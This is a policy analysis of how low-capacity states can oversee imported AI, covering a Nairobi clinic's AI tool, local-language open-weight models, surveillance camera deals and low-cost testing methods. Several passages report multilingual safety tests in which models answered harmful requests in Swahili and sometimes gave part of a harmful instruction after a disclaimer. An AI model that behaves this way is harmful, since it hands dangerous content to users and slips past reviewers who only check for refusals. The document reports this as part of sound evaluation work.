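These are relative reductions, and they leave many errors. The study estimated that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000, out of about 400,000 visits. That is 5.5 fewer diagnostic errors and about 7 fewer treatment errors in every 100 visits. Dividing by the relative reductions gives the approximate rates without the tool:

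5.5 / 0.16 ≈ 34 diagnostic errors per 100 visits

7.25 / 0.13 ≈ 56 treatment errors per 100 visits

With the tool, the rates would be about 29 and 49. The doctors counted small errors as well as dangerous ones, so these numbers don't mean that half of Penda's patients came to harm. But they suggest that clinicians working without any check aren't a safe baseline to compare AI with. Holding the tool back until it was perfect would also have meant more errors in the meantime.

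The evidence is weakest on patients' health. About 4 per cent of patients in both groups said afterwards that they weren't feeling better, and the small difference between the groups could easily be chance. The doctors also judged the written records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could reduce the errors visible on paper by more than it improves the care. OpenAI's staff also helped to run and write the study. PATH, an American health charity, has led a separate randomised trial to measure the effect on patients, which the first study could not settle.

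The tool alone was not enough. Clinicians had to ask an earlier version for advice, and Penda redesigned it to show advice when needed. Penda also had senior colleagues coach the clinicians, and it tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. Among clinicians with the tool, that share fell from more than a third to about a fifth.

That work was a safety practice, and the clinic did most of it. OpenAI supplied the model and helped to study the results. The state was less directly involved. It licenses clinics and clinicians, and it requires an ethics committee to approve research on patients, which a committee at the charity Amref Health Africa did. None of this required an AI law. If AI Consult gives bad advice and a clinician follows it, the patient can still complain about the clinician and the clinic, but she would find it much harder to make a claim against OpenAI.

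Penda has the records to notice a problem with the tool and can switch it off. OpenAI can also withdraw or change the model, and the American order that suspended Claude Fable 5 showed that a foreign government can force a provider to do so. If the tool were withdrawn, Penda's clinicians would go back to working without it, so the clinics could stay open.

### Sunflower and Jacaranda's Swahili model

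Other organisations in East Africa have trained open-weight models further in local languages. The Ugandan non-profit Sunbird AI built Sunflower, a pair of models that cover most of Uganda's languages, on Alibaba's Qwen 3. Munga reports that Sunbird AI's newer work uses Google's Gemma.

Sunbird's 2025 paper on Sunflower mainly reports how well the models understand and translate Ugandan languages. On those tasks, they beat the leading hosted models in most of the languages tested. These results matter for safety, because a model that misunderstands a question in Lugbara can't answer it safely. But they don't show whether Sunflower refuses a harmful request in Luganda as reliably as Qwen does in English, or gets an infant's dose right. Alibaba's tests don't show this either, because they don't cover Sunbird's fine-tuning. Switching from Qwen to Gemma would also mean repeating any earlier tests,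 because a different company trained Gemma to refuse harmful requests.

Sunflower's weights are also public, so a developer in Gulu can download the model and put it into an advice service for farmers without telling anyone. Sunbird has no more control over that developer than Alibaba has over Sunbird. A Ugandan official who wants to check the farmers' service can at least question the people who trained the model on local languages, because they are in Kampala.

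Jacaranda Health, a maternal health organisation in Kenya, trained the model it uses. Its free text message service, PROMPTS, sends advice to pregnant women and new mothers and answers their questions. In 2023 Jacaranda released UlizaLlama, a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 that it had trained further in Swahili, and it later built a successor on Llama 3. The service uses AI to sort incoming questions by urgency and help with replies. When a message mentions a danger sign, such as bleeding, help desk staff follow up and refer the woman to a hospital.

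Jacaranda's help desk probably does more for safety than anything in the model's weights. Nurses were answering mothers' questions before Jacaranda introduced the language model, so it already had staff who could recognise a dangerous message and a procedure for acting on one. This is close to what Acharya calls localisation, in which a new norm attaches to an existing practice. But UlizaLlama is publicly released, so anyone can download it without the help desk, and then most of the protection is missing.

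Meta's licence for Llama 2 carries a norm by prohibiting use of the model for the unlicensed practice of medicine. As with other downloaded models, compliance depends in practice on the deployer. Relying on the deployer seems adequate for Jacaranda, which employs trained staff and works with public hospitals, but it would be poor protection against a company selling miracle cures by text message.

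### Police cameras sold as a package

"Safe city" systems are an older and larger import. A police force buys cameras, software that recognises faces or number plates, a command centre and a communications network as one package, often from Huawei and often with Chinese credit. Steven Feldstein's 2019 survey for the Carnegie Endowment found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. Huawei supplied at least 50 of those countries, and American companies supplied 32.

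Kenya's parliament passed the Data Protection Act in 2019, five years after Safaricom and Huawei began installing about 1,800 surveillance cameras in Nairobi and Mombasa. Uganda passed its data law in 2019, while it was rolling out a $126 million Huawei camera system, and issued detailed regulations in 2021. The Ugandan law lets officials collect personal data without consent for national security or to investigate crimes, which covers most of what police do with cameras.

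In November 2020, Ugandan security forces arrested the presidential candidate Bobi Wine, and protests followed. Police arrested more than 800 people and said they had used the camera system to track down suspects. Some protesters had been violent, and identifying violent suspects is ordinary police work. But the police decided for themselves whom to look for, and Wine's supporters had little reason to trust that decision.

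A Wall Street Journal investigation in 2019 reported that Huawei employees had helped intelligence officers in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. In Uganda, they reportedly helped officers get into the messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician. Huawei denied it, and the newspaper didn't find that executives in China had known or approved. If the account is right, the supplier's staff helped officials misuse the equipment it had sold them.

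There is also little evidence that the cameras did what the seller promised. Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46 per cent between 2014 and 2015 in the parts of Kenya its system covered. Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin of CSIS compared this with the police service's figures, which showed a smaller fall in Nairobi and a rise in Mombasa. The two sets of figures cover different areas, so the police figures don't disprove the claim. Still, a government that bought the system because of Huawei's number should have asked for an independent check.

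The evidence from these cases suggests that legal controls did not come with the equipment. A safe city contract can include operator training and passwords for the command centre, but it can't supply a judge who demands a warrant. The government would have to add that safeguard, and it is also the customer. The same problem arises with American technology, as when a consultant used Claude to build surveillance software for Mali's intelligence service. Anthropic could at least withdraw its help, whereas a police force that owns its cameras can keep using them.

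### What these cases can and can't prove

These cases are not a random sample. Journalists wrote about Rwanda and Kenya because the governments held signing ceremonies, and about safe cities because of reported abuses. Penda and OpenAI chose to publish a study that went well. A clinic that tried a similar tool, found it useless and dropped it would probably have published nothing.

The cases are also mostly from Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda. Kenya has independent courts, active campaign groups and a data commissioner, and the same agreements might turn out worse in a country with none of these. The cases also leave out the smallest users, such as a rural clinic whose manager pays for a chatbot by card. The Penda case shows that a private clinic in a lower-income country can carry out a serious safety practice without an AI law, but this may be unusual because few clinics have a software team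 or OpenAI's help.

The cases also cannot show whether hosted or open-weight models are safer, because they differ much more in how the AI is used than in how the model is supplied. Penda's tool advises trained staff, Jacaranda's serves patients by text message, and the cameras serve the police. In the table, "unnamed" means that the public accounts don't name anyone for the job.

| Case | Who tests it | Who watches it in use | Who can stop it | Who answers for harm |
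|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda: Claude in government | Anthropic tests the model; unnamed for local uses | The ICT ministry coordinates | The ministry, Anthropic, or the US government through an order to Anthropic | Unnamed |
| Kenya: declaration with Anthropic | Anthropic tests the model; evaluation is a topic for cooperation | The Prime Cabinet Secretary's office and the foreign ministry coordinate | Each agency that uses it, a Kenyan court, Anthropic or the US government | Kenyan law covers personal data; otherwise unnamed |
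| Penda Health: AI Consult | Penda and OpenAI, with outside doctors rating visits | Penda | Penda, OpenAI or the US government | The clinician and the clinic |
| Uganda: Sunflower | Sunbird AI, chiefly for language ability | Whoever deploys a copy | Each deployer, for its own copy | The deployer |
| Kenya: Jacaranda's Swahili model | Jacaranda | Jacaranda's help desk | Jacaranda, for its own service | Jacaranda |
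| Safe city systems | The supplier and the police | The police, who also use it | The government that bought it | The police, if a court will hear the case |

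## What can a state with few regulators do?

A ministry with a handful of officials can't inspect every clinic that uses an imported chatbot. It has six ways to oversee AI, ranging from a page in a contract to a public laboratory. The table ranks them roughly by cost, judged mainly by how many extra staff each needs.

| Option, cheapest first | Know what is in use | Test it | Stop it | Put harm right |
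|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing conditions for public bodies | Public systems only | Yes, before paying | Yes | Yes, through the supplier |
| Duties on deployers under existing law | Yes, if deployers report | The deployers do it | Yes | Yes, through the deployer |
| Reliance on foreign or joint tests | No | Partly | No | No |
| Supervised trials | Participants only | Yes | Participants only | If the trial's terms cover it |
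| Shared regional testing | No | Yes | No | No |
| A national institute | No | Yes | Only by advising others | No |

The more expensive options mostly improve testing. The other three abilities come from contracts and laws, many of which a poor state already has. It makes sense to begin with those three, because a test result is of little use to an official who doesn't know which clinics to warn.

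### Conditions in government contracts

When a public hospital buys a chatbot, the health ministry can refuse to pay until the chatbot passes a test, as any customer could. A standard clause could require the supplier to:

- name the model and its version, and give notice before either changes;
- pass a test in the patients' languages, using questions that the ministry chose;
- keep the messages so that an investigator can read them later;
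- accept that local courts will hear any claim.

Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD, has already drafted useful questions for a trial of AI systems. The form in its *1º Relatório Parcial de Monitoramento* asks companies when people should not use their tool, whether the model behind it updates automatically, and whether anyone warns them first. A ministry elsewhere could translate the form in a few hours.

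Nigeria relied on a clause of this kind to defeat European Dynamics' claims in arbitration, although the system in dispute was not AI. In Kenya, such clauses would belong in the later arrangements under the declaration with Anthropic.

Purchasing conditions don't apply to private clinics. They are also weak when a company gives the system away, since the ministry has no payment to withhold. A local supplier may be unable to promise notice of changes if the foreign provider doesn't announce them. A hospital manager in a hurry can sign the test form without running the test.

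### Duties on clinics and companies

A private clinic whose manager pays for a chatbot by card has no contract with the state, but it usually has a licence. The ministry could add a page about software to the licence conditions. A clinic that lets a program answer patients would have to tell the ministry which model it uses and in which languages, tell patients that a machine is answering, name someone who can switch it off, and report serious mistakes. These duties would fall on the clinic because the provider may have no office in the country.

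Regulators have begun to apply older laws to technology companies. Nigeria's consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million in July 2024 for taking users' data without permission, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025). In Brazil, the data protection authority (ANPD) and the regulators of particular industries are acting on AI without a general AI law, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). These examples show that an old law can bind a large foreign company, but not that hundreds of small clinics will report on themselves, which is harder to achieve.

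If the first clinic to report a mistake loses its licence, other clinics have a strong reason to keep quiet. The ministry would probably learn more if it promised that clinics reporting promptly would keep their licences in all but the worst cases. Even then, the reports could pile up unread, and a health licence doesn't cover a chatbot that advises farmers on pesticides.

### Using other people's tests

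Medicines regulators save work by using WHO's assessments instead of repeating them, and a ministry could treat a foreign test of an AI model used in clinics the same way. It would first confirm that the clinics run the version the foreign laboratory tested, then test only what the laboratory left out, such as performance in the local language.

One international test did include an African language, Swahili. Nine members of the international network of AI safety institutes, including Kenya, tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages (Vij et al., 2026). Singapore's institute led the work, which used more than 6,000 translated prompts. An AI model scored the answers and people checked the scores. Kenyan staff checked the Swahili scores and wrote up those results. The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Swahili. They also sometimes gave part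 of a harmful instruction after a disclaimer, which a checker looking only for refusals could miss.

A Tanzanian ministry choosing between those two models could use the results for free. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls the arrangement "extractive collaboration", because Kenya did not choose the models or the measures, and the records do not show that it has a right to repeat the test. The label seems harsh, given that Kenyan staff are credited co-authors and gained practice in testing. The complaint about repeating the test is more serious, because Google has since released newer Gemma models and nothing in the arrangement entitles Kenyan officials to have them tested the same way.

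### HealthAI's network

HealthAI, a non-profit in Geneva, is trying to bring something like reliance to AI in health. Its Global Regulatory Network began with the United Kingdom in June 2025 and had nine members a year later. The others were Singapore, India, Zambia, Vietnam, Brazil, Indonesia, Peru and the Philippines. HealthAI has also announced Portugal as the network's first member from the European Union.

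When a country joins, HealthAI reviews its rules on AI in health, holds a workshop there, writes a plan for closing the gaps and trains officials, according to HealthAI's *What is the GRN?*. Members can warn one another about harm through an early warning system. They also contribute to a directory of AI medical products that shows where national regulators have approved each one. The directory opened to the public on 18 November 2026, according to HealthAI's *Global Public Directory*.

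An official in Lusaka can now look up whether another country has approved a program that reads X-rays, which saves time. WHO's procedure for medicines goes much further, giving the importing regulator WHO's full assessment and 90 days to decide. HealthAI's description of membership includes neither a duty to use another member's assessment nor a deadline for deciding.

The directory also omits products that no regulator has approved. It won't include a chatbot that a programmer built on Qwen for a rural clinic and never registered as a medical product. WHO's first interim list of trusted medical device regulators names 12, according to RAPS's *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators*, but they too can help with an AI system only if its maker submitted it to them as a device.

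The early warning system could be more useful for unregistered chatbots, if clinics report mistakes to their own ministry. A report from Zambia that led Peru to suspend a product would be good evidence that the system works.

HealthAI checks a country's "regulatory readiness" before admitting it and offers help to countries that fall short. Rwanda agreed terms in late 2025 to join in early 2026, according to HealthAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), but it was not on the list of members in June 2026.

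### How many questions are enough?

Suppose Malawi's health ministry finds that foreign laboratories have tested an imported chatbot in English but not in Chichewa. The ministry could have a nurse check whether the chatbot gives dangerous answers about children's medicines by asking it questions in Chichewa and reading the replies.

Let p be the share of replies that are dangerous. The chance that one reply is safe is 1 − p, and the chance that n replies in a row are all safe is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The ministry wants at most a 5 per cent chance of missing the problem in this way, which gives

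(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides brings n down from the exponent:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The ministry rounds the answer up to a whole number.

| If this share of replies is dangerous | Questions needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For small failure rates, n is close to 3 divided by p, which is easy to work out by hand. At three minutes a reply, the nurse can read 299 replies in about 15 hours.

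A small test can therefore find a large problem. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) put the same 75 harmful requests to an open-weight Llama model in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and eight in Swahili, or 10.7 per cent. At that rate, about 30 requests in Swahili would usually have been enough to find an unsafe answer. The experiment took about two hours on a desktop-class computer, and software did the translating and grading. The requests came from a standard set of harmful prompts, so the result is about misuse and is weak evidence about the model's answers on doses.

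If the nurse finds one dangerous answer, the ministry can act on it without knowing the exact failure rate. A clean result is much weaker evidence. The zero in English came from only 75 requests, and a model that failed 4 per cent of the time would also score zero nearly one time in twenty. Even 299 safe replies don't show that the chatbot is safe, because one that gives a dangerous answer once in 200 replies would produce that result more than one time in five. In a clinic that handles 10,000 messages a month, that chatbot would give about 50 dangerous answers a month.

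The formula also assumes that the result of one question doesn't help to predict the result of another. Suppose the nurse writes 300 questions by wording each of 30 topics in ten ways, and the chatbot gets each topic either wholly right or wholly wrong. She has then effectively run only 30 tests, and can count on noticing a failure rate only if it is about 10 per cent or higher. Adding topics is more useful than adding wordings, though a few rewordings help because the same model can answer a reworded question differently.

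The questions should also resemble what patients send. A nurse in the capital may write tidy Chichewa, while patients misspell words, mix in English and leave out the child's age, so real messages with the names removed are a better source. But a random sample may contain few dangerous cases. If 2 per cent of messages are about infant doses, 299 random messages will include about six. The ministry would do better to run a separate set of 299 questions on infant doses and report that result on its own.

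Mistakes in grading also matter. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI model to judge whether answers in English and Swahili meant the same thing, and its judgements matched those of a native Swahili speaker 95 per cent of the time. One disagreement was over "ni utoto tu", roughly "it is just childishness", which the Swahili speaker heard as harsher than the English "they're still learning".

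A grader with 95 per cent agreement makes about 15 mistakes in 299 replies. If the chatbot's true failure rate is 1 per cent, only about three of those replies are dangerous. So a person has to read everything the software flags and a good share of what it passes. If the nurse doing this notices only four dangerous answers in five, she needs 373 questions instead of 299 for the same 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

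All of this applies only to the version the nurse tested, so the ministry needs to be told about updates and needs someone to repeat the test.

### Supervised trials

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries its product under a regulator's supervision, within agreed limits and for a fixed time. This resembles the "test and learn" approach that Kenya's central bank took to mobile money. By mid-2026 there were 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026). *Regulatory sandboxes for AI in the majority world* (2025) compares examples from Brazil, Colombia, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand, and argues that learning quickly is especially valuable in countries with no AI rules yet.

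Brazil's example shows how much work this takes. The ANPD is supervising three companies through six rounds of testing, and the University of São Paulo does the technical work. One company makes security software for AI systems, another manages crowds on railways, and the third, Prevvine, sells a medical system that uses language models adapted to Brazil.

The first round began on 18 March 2026 and consisted entirely of preparation. It took three attempts to connect Prevvine's system to the university's testing software, which records every prompt, answer and human judgement. The security company's plan was too broad, so the organisers narrowed it. The ANPD lists a five-member commission and a supervision team of two, in addition to the university's staff. That is a lot of staff per product, since only three companies took part.

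For the medical system, the plan was for five health professionals from different parts of Brazil to write 30 prompts each. By the formula above, 150 independent questions give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure if the system fails 2 per cent of the time. Five professionals from different regions will probably think of more varied questions than one would, which helps make the questions independent.

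Prevvine came fourth in ANPD's *Resultado final do Edital nº 2/2025*, a tenth of a point behind a company that is not among the three participants in the later monitoring report. If that company had kept its place, Prevvine would have been left out and Brazil's trial would have included no medical system. What officials learn in a sandbox depends on who applies, and a clinic that doesn't think of its chatbot as a regulated product won't apply.

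The Datasphere Initiative found that companies hesitate to join sandboxes because they worry about trade secrets, liability, slow reviews and whether anything will come of taking part. Companies also often struggle to move products from the sandbox into real use, especially in another country. The Initiative recommends that regulators recognise one another's sandboxes, which would be another form of reliance.

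A poor state with no spare staff should probably reserve sandboxes for a few uses where a mistake would be serious and the product will soon reach many patients. For an ordinary appointment chatbot, the licence condition is enough.

### Sharing a laboratory

Neighbouring countries with a common language can share much of the work of testing AI in it. People speak Swahili in Kenya, Tanzania and the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, and Hausa in Nigeria and Niger. Several health ministries could use the same well-made set of Swahili questions about fever. Each would still have to check the answers against its own treatment guidelines, because the recommended medicine can differ between countries.

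Shared testing of AI across Africa is still mostly a proposal. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* calls for tests in more than 25 African languages as part of an early warning system. Eswatini's testing laboratory is also only planned. The closest existing example is the joint test that Singapore led, which was not regional. Medicine regulation is a better precedent, because southern African countries have reviewed medicines together since 2013.

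A shared laboratory can't order a clinic to do anything, so its usefulness depends on the ministries that receive its results. Governments may also argue for years about where to put it, and the African Medicines Agency took seven years to get from treaty to committees. Languages spoken in only one country, such as Igala in Nigeria, would be the easiest to leave out, though foreign tests neglect them most. If the laboratory publishes all its questions, developers may train their models on them, and the models will then do better on the test than with patients. It should keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

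Neighbouring states could start testing AI systems together without a shared building. Three ministries could each write 100 test questions about children's medicines, then exchange and translate them, so that each would have 300 questions after writing only 100.

### A national institute

A national AI safety institute could test whatever the government asked it to, without waiting for Singapore or a regional committee. It would need engineers, language specialists, clinicians, computers and, for hosted models, the provider's cooperation. That makes it the most expensive option and the slowest to produce results.

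Money doesn't guarantee access to the models, as Britain found when Anthropic declined to submit its latest one for testing. Open-weight models avoid that problem, so a small institute could usefully start with them.

The larger danger for a poor state is an institute whose staff mainly attend meetings. A government could test its commitment cheaply by asking three people in the medicines regulator to run the Chichewa test every time the chatbot changes. If they have stopped after a year, a larger body would probably fail too. If they are still running it and get more requests than they can handle, the government has a good reason to expand the work. An institute makes more sense for a country as populous and multilingual as Nigeria than for one the size of Eswatini.

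### Objections to low-cost oversight

Testing a clinic's chatbot does nothing to reduce the dangers of the most advanced models, such as their use in attacks from abroad on hospital computers. No importing state can control these dangers alone, and most have little say in the forums that might. The Tony Blair Institute counts 118 countries, mainly in Africa, Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region, that take part in none of the seven prominent international AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

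The checks are still worth doing, although the objection is right about what they can't do. Having a nurse read 299 replies takes no one away from work on controlling advanced AI, and a wrong dose harms a child whatever happens in California or Beijing. Some of the low-cost measures also help a little with the larger danger. If officials know which model each clinic uses, they can warn the right clinics the day somebody finds a serious flaw. Hospitals that can fall back on paper records will also suffer less from an attack. The main risk is that a minister mistakes a good result on doses for proof that AI in general is safe, so testers should publish both what they tested and what they didn't.

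Another complaint is that checks delay services people need. India's technology ministry issued an advisory telling companies to get government approval before launching new AI tools, then withdrew the requirement after the industry objected. In health care, delay can also mean more treatment errors. The study at Penda Health in Nairobi estimated that its AI tool would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year. On that estimate, a six-month wait for a licence would mean errors in about 14,500 visits that the tool could have prevented, compared with about 160 for a two-day test. Many of those errors are minor, and the study didn't show that patients recovered better, so these are not counts of people harmed.

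That calculation is a good argument against a licensing queue, but a weak one against a two-day test. It also holds only if the tool is known to help. Penda had evidence that its tool did, but a clinic with an untested chatbot doesn't know whether each month of delay prevents mistakes or prolongs them. The most reasonable rule is to match the wait to the danger. A booking chatbot could start at once, while one that advises on doses would wait until the nurse had finished reading.

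States also struggle to keep the people they train to test AI, who leave for technology companies or move abroad. The Tony Blair Institute lists a shortage of skilled people, made worse by this brain drain, among the main obstacles to regulating AI in poorer countries. A national institute with a few highly trained engineers will find it hard to keep them, because the state can rarely match the salaries they are offered elsewhere.

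Staff turnover does less harm to the cheaper options because they depend on ordinary staff. To take an invented figure, suppose each trained person has a one in four chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others. A ministry that trains one specialist has a 25 per cent chance of losing all its expertise within the year. If it instead trains three nurses to run the test part-time, the chance of losing all three is under 2 per cent. The chance of losing at least one is still 58 per cent, so the ministry has to keep the questions and grading instructions in a shared file and train a replacement in most years.

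Short courses can reach many people, though many drop out. HealthAI's online course on responsible AI for participants in sub-Saharan Africa, held in November 2025, had 430 registrations. The first session drew 128 people, and each of the other three drew between 50 and 90. A university can also hold the expertise, as in Brazil, so the skills stay in the country even if an official leaves the regulator. When a nurse moves from the ministry to a private clinic, the ministry loses her habit of testing, but patients still benefit from it.
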